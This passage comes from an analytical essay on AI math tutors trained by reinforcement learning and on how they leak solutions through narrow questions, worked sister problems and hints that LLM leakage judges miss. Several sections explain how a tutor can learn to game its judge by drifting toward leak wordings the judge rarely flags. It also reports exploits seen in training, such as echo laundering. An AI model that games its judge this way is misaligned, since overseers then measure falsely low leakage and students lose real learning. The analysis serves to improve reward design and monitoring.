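The student's replies don't reliably show whether the student could solve the problem alone, either. Suppose a student would solve it alone a quarter of the time but answers each of six narrow questions correctly 95% of the time. The chance of getting all six right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, even if the tutor never corrects a reply. The transcript would show nearly all correct answers, but not whether the student could have chosen the steps, because the tutor never asked the student to choose them.

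The leakage judges in TutorRL and EDUARDO read the whole dialogue, so in principle they can detect a solution revealed across several questions. However, EDUARDO's judge must quote a tutor message as evidence for each rejection. It can do this if one question contains the key step, as in Macina and colleagues' example of a tutor asking what the student gets after factoring out x. If the tutor has split the key step among several questions, there may be no single message to quote.

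Counting types of message has the same weakness. Macina and colleagues classified the 27B tutor's moves before and after training. Supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2% of moves, and guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. The tutor told students less after training, but these figures don't measure how much the guiding questions left for students to work out.

### Funnelling and focusing

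Teachers led students to answers with step-by-step questions long before language models existed. In 1998, Terry Wood, who studied how teachers and students interact in mathematics lessons, distinguished two patterns of questioning. In funnelling, the teacher's questions follow the teacher's own route to the answer. In focusing, the teacher listens to how students are thinking and asks them to explain and develop their ideas. *Questioning Our Patterns of Questioning* (Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle, 2005) illustrates both with eighth-grade lessons.

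In their funnelling example, the class needs the equation of a line through (0, 0) and (4, 1). The teacher asks for the slope. When nobody replies, the teacher asks for the rise from 0 to 1 and the run from 0 to 4, and the students say 1 and 4. The students and the teacher then say the slope, 0.25, in unison. The students give 0 as the y-intercept, and the teacher puts the equation together.

All four student replies are correct. But Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle point out that the students could answer just by subtracting numbers the teacher had picked out, without thinking about how rise, run and slope are related. They quote Wood's remark that a child in this position only needs to respond to "surface linguistic patterns".

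They then rewrite the lesson to show how the teacher could have focused it. After the same silence, the teacher asks what students think of when they hear the word "slope". The students recall measuring staircases at school and dividing how far a step went up by how far it went back. When the class returns to the line, some students say the slope is 1/4 and others say 4/1. One student argues for 4, but another objects that a slope of 4 would be steeper than a staircase that goes up as much as it goes forward, and this line is flatter than that.

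In the original lesson, the teacher asked for the rise and the run separately and said the result along with the class, so a student who would have confused 1/4 with 4 by dividing the wrong way round had no chance to show it. Funnelling can therefore hide the misunderstanding the teacher most needs to find. The same thing happened in the calculator dialogue, where the tutor praised a muddled reply and moved on without asking what the student meant.

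The rewritten lesson is invented, so the comparison explains the distinction but does not prove that focusing teaches more. In *Computationally Identifying Funneling and Focusing Questions in Classroom Discourse*, Alic, Demszky and colleagues cite earlier classroom research for their statement that focusing significantly improves students' achievement and confidence. They contribute a set of 2,348 teacher utterances labeled as funneling, focusing or neither, and models trained to tell these categories apart. Such labels can identify narrowly worded questions. Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle argue that a question is too small a unit to judge alone and that teachers should look at what follows it. That seems right for leakage, because the same narrow question can begin a funnel or clear up a detail in the student's own plan.

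### The Topaze effect

In *Les « effets » du « contrat didactique »* (1983), Guy Brousseau, a French researcher in mathematics education, explained why teachers slide into asking ever easier questions, using an example from Marcel Pagnol's play *Topaze*. The schoolmaster Topaze is dictating a sentence about sheep, "des moutons", to a pupil. The plural s is silent in French, but after looking over the pupil's shoulder, Topaze starts to pronounce it, saying "moutonsse". When the pupil looks baffled, Topaze explains that there was not just one "moutonne" but several "moutonsse". This turns an exercise in spelling and grammar into one about sounds. A pupil who finally writes the s has shown that he can hear it, but not necessarily that he knows the plural rule.

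Brousseau uses the term "Topaze effect" for cases where a teacher, in trying to get the right answer, empties the questions of their meaning and content. The teacher may simply dictate the answer or, in less trivial forms, hide it in a code that the pupil can read. The pupil then answers correctly without using the knowledge that the lesson was meant to teach, and everyone avoids embarrassment. *Theory of didactical situations in mathematics* (2002), the English edition of his work, describes a teacher who knows the required answer in advance and chooses easier and easier questions that lead to it, until the knowledge to be taught disappears.

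Brousseau thinks this can happen to any teacher in any subject, so he does not blame incompetence. The teacher seems to need a correct answer at all costs but cannot bring himself to give it directly. In TutorRL, the test and the judges put the tutor under two similar pressures, and asking easier questions satisfies both. The comparison is limited because a teacher also has duties to the pupil that a reward formula does not contain. But it suggests that these two pressures ordinarily lead to funnelling, even if nobody intends it.

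He also describes a variant in which the teacher avoids admitting failure by treating an ordinary response as a sign of real knowledge. He calls it the Jourdain effect, after the Molière character who is delighted to learn that he has been speaking prose. The calculator dialogue ends this way, when the tutor credits the student with a discovery for multiplying 9 by 9.

### Help for a student who is stuck

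A student who is stuck needs some help, and a narrow question may be the smallest help that works. Brousseau himself writes that a teacher has a social obligation to help a student who cannot solve the problem. Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle accept that even the slope questions could be scaffolding, a temporary support in which the teacher demonstrates what students can ask themselves when they look for the equation of a line. For the questions to serve this purpose, they say, the teacher has to discuss with the students why the questions matter, and ask the questions less often until the students ask them on their own.

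Macina and colleagues also treat funnelling as a matter of degree when they evaluate finished tutors. A judge model rates the teaching in each dialogue from 1 to 5. A tutor that funnels mildly can still get a 4, while leading the student through trivial steps fits the description of a 3. To get a 5, the tutor must start with the smallest hint that gets the student moving and give more only when necessary.

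What happened before a question is therefore a better guide to whether it is leakage or help than its wording, which cannot settle the matter. In the slope lesson the class had fallen silent, so some help was warranted, though the teacher did not find out why the class was silent. In the calculator dialogue the student had offered half an idea, and the tutor immediately supplied the rest. Asking "Which number has 9 as its square root?" would have given less away, because the student would still have had to think of squaring. In the sequence dialogue the student answered every question easily, so nothing in the printed excerpt suggests that the student needed them.

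It also matters whether the questions follow the student's plan or the tutor's. Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle describe a real lesson in which students know that a line has slope 1.5 and passes through (5, 9.5), and have to find the y-intercept. A student named Becky suggests entering y = 1.5x into a graphing calculator, reading off the value at x = 5, which is 7.5, and subtracting it from 9.5. The teacher, who has not seen this method before, asks her to explain it again, restates her steps for the class, and finally asks whether she is saying that the y-intercept is 2.

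In the printed exchange, the teacher put the answer, 2, inside a question before any student had said it, so a judge that applied EDUARDO's rules literally would reject the dialogue. In the calculator dialogue, the student wrote 81 before the tutor called it the answer, so this rule would not catch the tutor. Yet Becky made all the decisions in her solution, and the teacher did one subtraction. The calculator tutor made the decision and left the student to do the multiplication. For these two dialogues, asking who first made each decision gives a more sensible verdict than asking who first stated the answer. The decision test is harder to automate, because a judge has to work out which decisions the problem requires, and many problems have more than one solution.

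The clearest evidence of whether a chain of questions was scaffolding or a funnel is how the student does later without it. Brousseau writes that a student has truly acquired a piece of knowledge only when she can use it in situations where nobody is guiding her. After scaffolding, the student should need fewer questions on the next similar problem, whereas after a funnel she will probably need the whole chain again.

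After EDUARDO training, the share of the 27B tutor's moves that asked the student to work independently fell to 0.0%. Macina and colleagues explain that withdrawing support in this way is useful only over several problems, while each of their dialogues covers one. A tutor trained on such dialogues may ask good questions, but it does not learn to eventually stop asking them, which Herbel-Eisenmann and Breyfogle require.

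## Worked analogous problems

A tutor can also give away a solution by making up a problem with the same solution steps but different numbers or a different story, and solving it in full. It then asks the student to solve the original problem the same way, which may only require swapping in the numbers.

### One pair worked through

Macina and colleagues print several pairs of sister problems, which they use to test the student after the dialogue. In the first problem of one pair, m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and the student must find m² − 2m + 1. In the second, r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and the student must find r² − 5r + 10. Their simulated student, working alone, solves each problem in 37.5% of attempts.

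Suppose a student is stuck on the first problem and the tutor demonstrates the second:

1. Since r is a root, r² − 5r − 4 = 0.
2. Moving the 4 to the other side gives r² − 5r = 4.
3. The expression r² − 5r + 10 begins with r² − 5r, so 4 can take its place.
4. The answer is 4 + 10 = 14.

The student now writes m² − 2m = 7 and 7 + 1 = 8, which is correct.

The hard part of this problem is seeing that the student doesn't need to find m. A student who misses this will probably use the quadratic formula, get m = 1 ± 2√2, and then have to square that and collect the terms. The demonstration already shows the shortcut, so the student only has to match the numbers in one problem to those in the other. Even the matching doesn't require algebra, because the tutor's answer was the last number in the equation plus the last number in the expression. A student who has no idea what a root is could try 7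 + 1.

### Why the rules allow it

EDUARDO's leakage judge accepts "demonstrating on a different example". The tutor's prompt permits this too, but only if the student has genuinely tried and cannot produce any attempt. The judge's rule omits that condition, so a tutor that demonstrates an analogous problem too early violates its prompt but may still pass the judge, as long as it doesn't name the key method before the student has attempted anything. A separate check addresses echo laundering by rejecting dialogues in which the tutor gets the student to repeat its words, but it doesn't cover a student who copies the worked example with new numbers.

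The leakage judge of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues checks for the final answer and key steps of the problem under discussion, and its instructions do not mention demonstrations on other problems. Their style judge is meant to reject one such demonstration, a reply that explains how to simplify fractions by working through 12/16 and 10/20. The stated reason is that the reply is too long, so a short demonstration could pass.

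Other definitions of leakage have the same gap. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, counts a leak if the tutor states part of the final answer or a key intermediate result, even in an equivalent form. For the student's problem those are 8 and m² − 2m = 7, and the demonstration contains neither. The keyword check in *Beyond Direct Answering* would catch a sister problem only if its solution contained the keywords of the original.

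*Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) proposes checks that a tutor's reply must pass before the student sees it. The checks allow examples with the same structure as the student's problem if the reply withholds the answer to that problem. But Kadir's definition of leakage also covers help that narrows the search so much that the student no longer constructs the key step. The demonstration above does this, so when an example closely matches the student's problem, the checks can allow a reply that the definition counts as leakage.

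Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026), in *Leaks by Installments*, measured how well such checks work. They gave 60 four-step word problems to two small language models told to tutor without giving away answers. Scripted students asked for full solutions to the same problems with different numbers. With no check in place, this gave the student the answer in 58% of attempts with one tutor and 100% with the other. Neither checking each reply for the final answer nor adding up what the tutor had revealed during the session changed these rates. Comparing the steps of the tutor's solution with those of the student's own problem lowered them to 8% and 18%. Because the students were scripted to ask for these solutions, the experiment shows what the checks miss, but not that tutors volunteer such solutions or that real students could use them.

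### Whether training leads tutors there

The rewards described so far could encourage a tutor to demonstrate the solution to an analogous problem. In TutorRL's test, the student can see the demonstration while it solves the original problem. EDUARDO's test hides the tutor's words and poses a new problem, but the student can still see its own turns. If the student has copied the demonstrated method to solve the original problem, those turns contain a complete solution that it can adapt to the new one.

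Training might not teach the tutor to leak solutions through worked analogous problems. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the tutor already shows occasionally. To use an analogous problem, the tutor has to invent one that has a clean solution and then solve it correctly, while a near-complete hint is shorter and doesn't require a new problem.

No published experiment appears to show a trained tutor drifting into this behavior. Macina and colleagues mention two other exploits they saw during development, echo laundering and empty turns that collected credit for progress the student made unaided. They also found that training raised the share of moves asking the student for justification from 9.0% to 21.8%, and remark that the tutor settled on this move when it could have given hints or analogies.

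That is mild evidence against such a drift. However, they counted the moves in simulated replays of human tutoring sessions, not in the training dialogues, and they give no figure for worked analogous problems. The dialogues that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print contain no such problems either. A tutor could still use them to give away solutions, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

### The worked-example effect

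If a trained tutor did start to demonstrate sister problems, it might still be teaching well. Students often learn more from studying solved problems than from solving every problem themselves, which psychologists call the worked-example effect. In the typical experiment, as the Learning Scientists' blog post *Worked Examples* describes it, one group alternates between studying examples and solving problems, while the other only solves problems. The group that studied examples generally does better on a test afterwards.

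*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 effect sizes from 55 studies, which ranged from elementary school to college level. The average effect was 0.48 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, an average student who studied examples would do better than about 68% of the students who did not. The effect was medium-sized both when students were first learning a skill and when they were practicing it.

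This is good evidence for examples, but two features of the research limit what it implies about tutors. First, the studies compared examples with more standard practices such as solving practice problems, according to the University of Delaware, where Barbieri works. A tutor that asks well-chosen questions is a stronger alternative to examples than a page of exercises is.

*Scaffolding Problem Solving with Annotated, Worked-Out Examples to Promote Deep Learning* (2006) describes an experiment with two versions of Andes, a tutoring program for college physics. When students asked for help, one version gave graded hints and the other gave annotated worked examples. The examples were at least as effective as the hints. EDUARDO's prompt allows something close to these examples. The result suggests that a blanket ban on demonstrations could remove a useful form of help.

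The second feature is the timing of the test. In the typical experiment, students study the examples in one phase and take the test in another, so a good score means they have retained something. Problems solved right after an example count as practice. TutorRL's reward, by contrast, uses the solve rate on a problem that the student attempts with the tutor's demonstration in view. A high solve rate could reflect the worked-example effect, but copying would also produce one.

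*Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (2026) cites a review of worked examples in programming, which found that results depend strongly on what students do with an example and how well it fits their prior knowledge. A student who already knows the method gains little from seeing it again and may learn more by practicing, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. The simulated student usually fails most of the problems in TutorRL's training set, and these are the problems where an example should help most. This reason for showing examples no longer applies once the student has learned the method.

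It's less clear whether a tutor should ask the student to explain the example. The programming paper also cites research in which learners who explained the principles behind a solution gained more transferable understanding. But Barbieri and colleagues found a smaller effect when studies paired examples with prompts to explain them. Students who explain things unprompted may differ from those who do it on request. Either way, adding "Can you explain why?" to a demonstration isn't enough to make it good teaching.

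### Final-step hints as worked examples

A similar dispute arose over hints in older tutoring programs. The Geometry Cognitive Tutor offers increasingly specific hints for each step of a problem, and after the last one, the student only has to type in the answer. Designers of such programs often treated skipping to the last hint as abuse. *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples* (Shih, Koedinger and Scheines, 2008) suggested that some students who did this were looking for a worked example and learned from it.

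They tested this with the logs of 39 students who had taken a test before and after using the program. They estimated how long each student spent thinking about final hints by taking the time between seeing a hint and entering the answer, subtracting typing time, and adding any time spent reflecting afterwards. They used medians so that a student who left the room for ten minutes would not distort the estimate.

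Students who thought longer about the hints learned more. The correlation with learning gain was 0.48 among students who used the ordinary program and 0.41 among those who also had to justify their answers by citing a theorem. In the ordinary group, total time spent on the program had a weaker correlation with learning gain, 0.23, so working longer does not fully explain the result.

The samples were very small. The correlation of 0.48 comes from 18 students, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.77. The study is also correlational, and diligent students may both think longer about hints and learn more for other reasons. Thinking time had almost no correlation with first-test scores, so prior knowledge is an unlikely explanation, but diligence is still a possible one.

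If Shih and colleagues are right, the same hint can reveal one step and teach the student how to do the next. Its effect depends on how the student uses it, which a leakage judge cannot determine from a transcript. For example, a student who understood the root demonstration and one who only matched the numbers would both write 7 + 1 = 8.

### Where copying ends

One way to tell the two apart is to vary how similar the example is to the student's problem. In the table, the tutor always demonstrates the problem about r, while the student's problem becomes less and less like it.

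| Student's equation | Find | Answer | What the example leaves to the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² − 2x − 7 = 0 | m² − 2m + 1 | 8 | Matching the numbers |
| x² − 6x + 7 = 0 | m² − 6m + 1 | −6 | Seeing that the 7 becomes −7 when it moves across |
| x² − 2x − 7 = 0 | 2m² − 4m + 1 | 15 | Seeing that 2m² − 4m is twice m² − 2m |
| x² − 2x − 7 = 0 | m² + 49/m² | 18 | Dividing the equation by m to get m − 7/m = 2, then squaring |

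A student who just adds the last two numbers gets the first problem right but wrongly answers 8 to the second. The last problem shares little with the example except the idea of using the equation without solving it.

At each distance, an experimenter would measure three success rates for the simulated student: p₀ with no help, p_E with the worked example alone, and p_S with a full solution to the problem itself. The example's share of the help that a full solution would give is then

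share = (p_E − p₀) / (p_S − p₀)

Suppose the student solves the first problem in 6 of 16 attempts alone, in 15 with the example and in all 16 with the full solution. The example adds 9 of the 10 correct attempts that the full solution adds, a share of 0.9, so showing the example is nearly the same as handing over the solution. If the third problem has the same rates alone and with the full solution, but the student solves it in only 8 attempts with the example, the share is 0.2 and the student still has most of the work to do.

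A high success rate alone does not prove copying, because a student who learned the method from the example would also succeed. The change in success as problems become less like the example is more informative. If success drops sharply when only a sign changes, the student was probably matching numbers, whereas a gradual decline suggests that some of the method carried over.

The experimenter could also check for copying by putting a deliberate mistake in the example. If the tutor wrote r² − 5r = −4 and concluded that the answer was 6, a student who copied would write −7 + 1 = −6 for the original problem, while one who understood the method would still get 8. Human students should also be tested again later without the example, since they can remember what they learned from it.

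Current rules make no such distinctions. EDUARDO's judge accepts demonstrations on other problems, however similar they are. Muttineni and colleagues instead propose a check that treats a step as revealed if the student has seen the same type of operation demonstrated and can already work out the step's inputs. Under this check, fully working through a problem with the same steps reveals the whole solution.

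The scripted honest students still finished 98% of problems under this check, but they asked only for hints and single steps. The figure therefore doesn't measure what students would lose if a tutor could no longer give them examples. A cutoff based on the measured share would allow distant examples and reject close ones, but it would have to be set separately for different students, because a stronger student can work out more of the solution from the same example.

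## How leakage is judged for reward

A near-complete hint, a chain of narrow questions or a worked example lowers the tutor's reward only if the leakage judge rejects the dialogue. TutorRL uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as its judge, and EDUARDO uses the newer and larger Qwen3.6-27B. Both are general-purpose models that get their definition of leakage from a prompt, so the prompt's wording largely determines which kinds of help the tutor can give without penalty.

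### Two written rules

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues prompt the judge to decide whether the tutor guided the student properly or revealed too much too early. The tutor may not give the full answer upfront, reveal all key steps in a single message without involving the student, or walk through the entire solution without engaging the student "meaningfully". It may confirm correct reasoning, correct mistakes and elaborate on a point the student does not understand.

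The prompt also contains four example verdicts. In one accepted example, the tutor asks which technique suits the integral of a product, and the student suggests integration by parts. In one rejected example, a student asks how to compute the limit of sin(5x)/x, and the tutor replies that it is 5. Most of the leaks described so far fall between these two, where the verdict depends on how the judge interprets "meaningfully".

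Macina and colleagues give their judge three grounds for rejection:

- The tutor states the final answer, in any form, before it appears in one of the student's turns.
- The tutor names the key method, formula or substitution before the student has attempted anything.
- The tutor lays out the complete solution path and leaves the student only arithmetic or restating.

The judge treats a hint that names, presupposes or performs the key step as if the tutor had stated that step, even if the hint is phrased as a question. Anything else passes, including a method that the tutor names after the student's first attempt.

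TutorRL's rule is mostly about how much the tutor reveals at once, while the first two EDUARDO grounds are about whether the student or the tutor came first. Order is easier to check in a transcript than meaningful engagement, but it can be a weak test. Under the EDUARDO tutor's prompt, a guess counts as an attempt, and the student is prompted to open with its initial thoughts. If the judge is equally lenient, a poor guess in the student's first message allows the tutor to name the method in its first reply. Likewise, if a student writes that the answer might be 48 or 50, the tutor may then say which is correct.

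### One exchange under both rules

In an invented problem, a shop raises an item's price by 20% and later cuts the new price by 20%, to 48 euros. The student has to find the original price. The hard part is seeing that the two changes multiply, so the original price times 1.2 times 0.8 is 48. Since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, the original price was 50 euros.

Suppose the student first asks how to solve the problem. The tutor asks what 1.2 × 0.8 is, and the student replies 0.96. The tutor then explains that 0.96 times the original price is 48 and asks for 48 ÷ 0.96. The student writes 50, and the tutor congratulates the student.

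TutorRL's judge would probably accept this exchange because the tutor never states the answer, it spreads the key steps over two messages, and the student replies to both. The judge could still reject it on a strict reading, because the prompt also has a warning against solving key steps without involving the student, who does only two calculations here. The same judge could easily give different verdicts on different votes.

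EDUARDO's judge should reject the dialogue because the tutor's first question contains the key method, and the student's "how do I do this?" does not count as an attempt. The judge can quote the tutor's question as evidence. The table compares this exchange with two variations.

| What happens | TutorRL's rule | EDUARDO's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The student asks for help, and the tutor asks the two questions above | Probably accepts | Rejects, because the method comes before any attempt |
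| The student first claims that the changes cancel out, and the tutor asks the same two questions | Probably accepts | Rejects only if the judge sees that the two questions form a complete solution path |
| After the same claim, the tutor asks whether both changes are 20% of the same amount | Accepts | Accepts |

In the second row, the wrong claim removes the clearest reason for rejection, even though the student does no more of the work. In the third row, the student has to work out why the changes don't cancel and what to do about it.

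### What the judge reads and returns

EDUARDO's judge receives the problem, the correct answer and the transcript, but not the tutor's private thinking. TutorRL's printed prompt has a placeholder for the conversation but not for the problem or its answer. A judge given only the conversation has to infer the problem from it and then work out which steps were key.

Whether the judge has the answer matters most when the tutor disguises it. If the tutor in the price problem says that the original price was half of 100 euros, a judge given the answer, 50, can recognize the leak at once. A judge without the answer has to solve the problem first or detect from the wording that the tutor is stating a result.

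Giving the judge the correct answer can also lead to wrong judgments. If the tutor confidently states a wrong result, a judge that compares that result with the correct answer finds no match and may report that nothing leaked. To catch such cases, EDUARDO uses a second judge that rejects dialogues containing false mathematics.

EDUARDO's judge must quote a tutor message to reject a dialogue, which makes it less likely to reject one on a general impression. The quote also lets a person check the verdict quickly, and a program could confirm that the quoted words occur in the transcript. Because the judge needs evidence only to reject, doubtful cases will tend to pass. TutorRL's judge writes out its reasoning before it accepts or rejects, but doesn't have to quote a message.

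Both judges give one verdict on a whole dialogue. Kadir's system checks replies before a student sees them, using a model that reads the conversation so far but judges only the next reply. Such a judge can detect accumulated hints and still identify the message that revealed too much. TutorRL would have to change its algorithm to use this information, because it gives every word the tutor wrote in a dialogue the same advantage.

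Both training judges also answer only yes or no, unlike PEARL's graded judge. On the five-point scale that Macina and colleagues use to evaluate finished tutors, a tutor that gives the complete solution immediately gets a 1, and one that walks the student through most of it after some brief guiding gets a 2. A yes-or-no judge should reject both, so the tutor gets no credit for moving from the first to the second. Grading on the five-point scale would reward that improvement, but the judge would have to draw four boundaries consistently instead of one.

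### From votes to a penalty

A language model can accept a dialogue once and reject it the next time, so both methods collect several votes. TutorRL runs the leakage prompt twice and the style prompt twice, and a single rejection among the four votes is enough to reduce the tutor's reward by λ. EDUARDO runs each of its two judges three times and takes the majority vote. A dialogue that fails either check gets a reward of −0.2.

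Suppose each vote rejects a dialogue with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of a rejection is then

any of n votes: 1 − (1 − q)^n

at least two of three votes: 3q²(1 − q) + q³

| Rejection rate per vote | Any of two | Any of four | Two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8% | 18.5% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 34.4% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 51.0% | 76.0% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 93.8% | 50.0% |
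| 70% | 91.0% | 99.2% | 78.4% |

If a judge catches a type of hint on 30% of votes, TutorRL's two leakage votes catch it 51% of the time and EDUARDO's majority 21.6%. TutorRL also rejects more good dialogues. If each of its four votes wrongly rejects 5% of good dialogues, the tutor loses λ in 18.5% of them. At the same error rate, EDUARDO's two majorities together would wrongly fail 1.4%.

A majority vote makes verdicts more consistent, but it lowers any rejection rate that is already below 50%, so leaks that the judge usually misses are penalized even less often. In the earlier invented example, a near-complete hint raises the solve rate by 40 points over honest guidance. If each vote catches 30% of hints and wrongly rejects 5% of guidance, then with a single vote, guidance is the better choice for the tutor once λ exceeds 1.6. The threshold falls to about 0.97 if either of two votes is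 enough to reject, and rises to about 1.9 if two of three votes are needed.

If a judge catches 70% of hints per vote, both rules separate hints from guidance by about 80 percentage points, but the majority rule wrongly rejects far fewer good dialogues. So a majority makes more sense with a judge that is usually right, while counting any rejection makes more sense with one that misses many hints but rarely raises false alarms.

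The choice of voting rule matters more when the judges disagree often. Kadir had three Gemini models judge 599 replies from a tutor without any checks. At least one model flagged 392 replies, but a majority flagged only 181.

Those were three different models. In TutorRL and EDUARDO, each judge votes several times on the same text, and these votes are not independent, because a model that misses a hint once will probably miss it again. Suppose the judge rejects a quarter of the hints on 90% of votes and the rest on 10%, which still averages 30%. Rejecting a text when either of two votes is against it then catches 39% of hints, compared with 51% if the votes were independent. Requiring two of three votes catches 26% instead of 22%. If the votes always agreed, both rules would catch 30%, and TutorRL's rate of false rejections would be 5% instead of 18.5%. The real figures probably lie between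 those for independent votes and those for votes that always agree.

More votes from one model thus mainly reduce random variation in the verdict and do little to catch hints that the model consistently fails to flag as leaks.

### Do judges agree with people?

Neither Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues nor Macina and colleagues report comparing their leakage judge's verdicts with teachers' verdicts. The experienced teachers who evaluated PEARL chose the dialogue they preferred overall, so their choices do not show whether they would have agreed with the judge about which dialogues leaked the answer.

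Kadir compares an automatic panel with human raters in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Three raters, whom Kadir does not describe as teachers, each assessed 240 outputs from a tutoring system, half from before its safety checks and half from after. A majority of the raters found leakage in 48 of the 236 outputs on which they reached a clear verdict. The automatic panel, which used the majority verdict of three Gemini models, caught 5 of those 48 leaks (a sensitivity of 0.104) and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 188 outputs (a specificity of 0.989).

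The panel and the raters gave the same verdict in 81% of cases, but a judge that accepted every dialogue would have agreed with the raters in 80%. When leaks are fairly rare, a judge can miss almost all of them and still have a high agreement rate, so researchers should report how many leaks a judge catches and how many good dialogues it rejects.

The raters did not agree well with each other either. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, pairs of raters scored between 0.24 and 0.63. The panel's kappa with the raters' majority, calculated from the counts above, was about 0.14. Some disagreement is unavoidable with a concept as vague as revealing too much, but the panel missed leaks far more often than it flagged leaks that weren't there.

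These figures do not transfer directly to TutorRL or EDUARDO, which use different models, different rules and whole training dialogues. Kadir also added the comparison after the main study and calls it exploratory. Still, the comparison makes the 10% catch rate in the earlier invented example more plausible. With a sensitivity of 0.104 and a false-alarm rate of 0.011, the weighted penalty would favor guidance over that hint only when λ exceeded about 4.3, well above the highest weight reported for TutorRL, 1.5.

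### Exact detectors

A designer can also write a program that searches the tutor's messages for the answer, instead of asking a model to judge them. A program always gives the same verdict on the same text, takes very little compute, and applies its rule regardless of any arguments in the messages. But tutors can express an answer in many ways, and harmless messages can contain the same number. In the price problem, a search for "50" would miss "half of 100" and would flag a message asking what 50% of the price was.

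Kadir tested a more elaborate program, which looks for the answer, numbers derived from it, equations and decisive operations. On a first set of 200 constructed replies, it caught 40% of the leaks and passed only 20% of the harmless replies. After Kadir revised the rules to fit this set, the program caught every leak and passed every harmless reply in it. On 200 new replies, in which the leaks encoded the solution in other forms, it passed 97% of the harmless replies but caught none of the leaks.

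A language model given the reference solution and the conversation did much better on the new set, catching 83% of the leaks and correctly passing 96% of the harmless replies. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because Kadir wrote all the test replies and designed this check after the program had failed. Still, the program's drop from 100% to zero shows that a detector's score on familiar leaks is a poor predictor of its score on unfamiliar ones.

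The program looked better on ordinary replies. On the 599 replies mentioned above, replacing whatever it rejected with a prepared response lowered the number flagged by a majority of judges from 181 to 11. Adding the language model to the program did not reliably lower that number further. But the program replaced 503 of the 599 replies, including at least 322 that were not among the 181 originally flagged.

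Blocking that many replies is a nuisance in a finished product and would be a bigger problem in a training reward. If a detector rejects most dialogues, many GRPO groups will contain only rejected dialogues, and the penalty will cancel out within them. A narrow search for plainly stated answers is more useful during training as a supplement to the model judge, since it could catch the occasional obvious leak that the judge misses.

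### Learning what the judge misses

If the judge misses some leaks at random, the effective penalty falls for all leaks. Consistently missing a particular kind of leak does more damage, because the tutor can learn to leak that way. The judge stays the same throughout training, while the tutor changes after every batch. Whenever two dialogues in a group leak equally and the judge rejects only one, GRPO makes the wording of the accepted one more likely. This can happen without the tutor having any representation of the judge or intending to deceive it.

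Suppose a tutor always leaks the answer and uses two wordings equally often. The judge rejects the first wording 60% of the time and the second 10%, so it rejects 35% of dialogues. Both wordings help the student equally, so if each rejection reduces the reward by λ, the second gets 0.5λ more reward on average. If training moves the tutor entirely to the second wording, the measured leakage rate falls from 35% to 10%, even though the tutor still leaks the answer in every dialogue.

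Macina and colleagues encountered a similar problem with echo laundering. To catch such behavior, they read conversations themselves and had an independent judge score how much of the work the student did without help. This monitoring can reveal gaps in the rules, but people must recognize a new behavior as leakage before they can write a rule against it.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say they use several judges to prevent overfitting to one judge model, but in their experiments all four votes come from the same Qwen model. The style prompt does not ask about leakage, so the same leakage judge votes twice. If that judge consistently misses a short, natural-sounding hint, the hint will usually pass all four votes.

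The same problem affects measurement if researchers use the training judge to evaluate the finished tutor. *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically* (Lee, Bae and colleagues, 2026) trained tutors of about eight billion parameters with a penalty weight of 0.75 and a leakage rule taken almost word for word from TutorRL. GPT-4o-mini judged leakage both during training and in the final evaluation. Training also rewarded the quality of the tutor's hidden reasoning, as graded by the same model.

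Adding this reward lowered the measured leak rate from 21.4% to 17.2% when the tutor's prompt described a well-known method for teaching problem solving. With an ordinary tutoring prompt, the rate was 18.0% without the reward and 18.2% with it. The drop may be real, or the tutor may have become better at leaking in ways that GPT-4o-mini misses. Measurements from the same judge cannot show which happened. Comparisons with models that never trained against this judge are also uneven, because only the trained tutors could adapt to its mistakes.

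### Judges from another model family

A judge from another developer can provide a partial check. TutorRL evaluates with Google's Gemma3-27B and EDUARDO with Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither of which scored the training dialogues. If a tutor has learned to leak answers in wording that only Qwen fails to recognize, an outside judge should detect those leaks, and the leak rate it measures should fall less during training than the rate Qwen measures. Leak rates also differ between judges in overall level, so the comparison has to be between changes over training.

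An outside judge cannot correct flaws in a rule it shares with the training judge. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues give Gemma the same leakage prompt that Qwen was given in training. If that prompt allows a tutor to spread the key steps over several messages, a different model that follows it faithfully will allow this too. Models from different developers may also miss the same leaks, because they learn from much of the same text. An outside judge used only in the final evaluation can expose a problem but has no effect on what the tutor learned.

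Using judges from several families during training would change what the tutor learns. The invented rates below assume that the two judges vote independently and that one rejection is enough.

| Wording of the leak | Judge A rejects | Judge B rejects | At least one rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 10% | 64% |
| Second | 10% | 60% | 64% |
| Third | 10% | 10% | 19% |

The tutor can escape most penalties from judge A alone by using the second or third wording, but only the third works against both judges. Adding the second judge catches leaks that one model happens to miss, but not those that both miss. Extra votes from judge A would catch far fewer of these leaks. The second judge also adds false rejections, so designers would need to check how often each judge rejects good guidance.

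Both methods currently pair a Qwen tutor with a Qwen judge. This might make matters worse if related models treat the same hints as harmless, though neither paper tests this. Lee and colleagues use an OpenAI judge for tutors built on a Qwen model, but they use the same judge for the evaluation. Choosing a judge unrelated to the tutor addresses a different risk from choosing an evaluator unrelated to the judge.

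Human labels could reveal gaps that all the model judges share, unless the raters apply the same flawed rule. The timing of the labels also matters. In the example with two wordings, the same judge catches 35% of leaks before the tutor is trained and 10% afterwards. Teachers who validated the judge on the untrained tutor's dialogues would overestimate how well it works on the trained tutor's. They would learn more from labeling dialogues that the judge accepted late in training, where the leaks it misses would have accumulated.

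## Penalty strength and the student's later success

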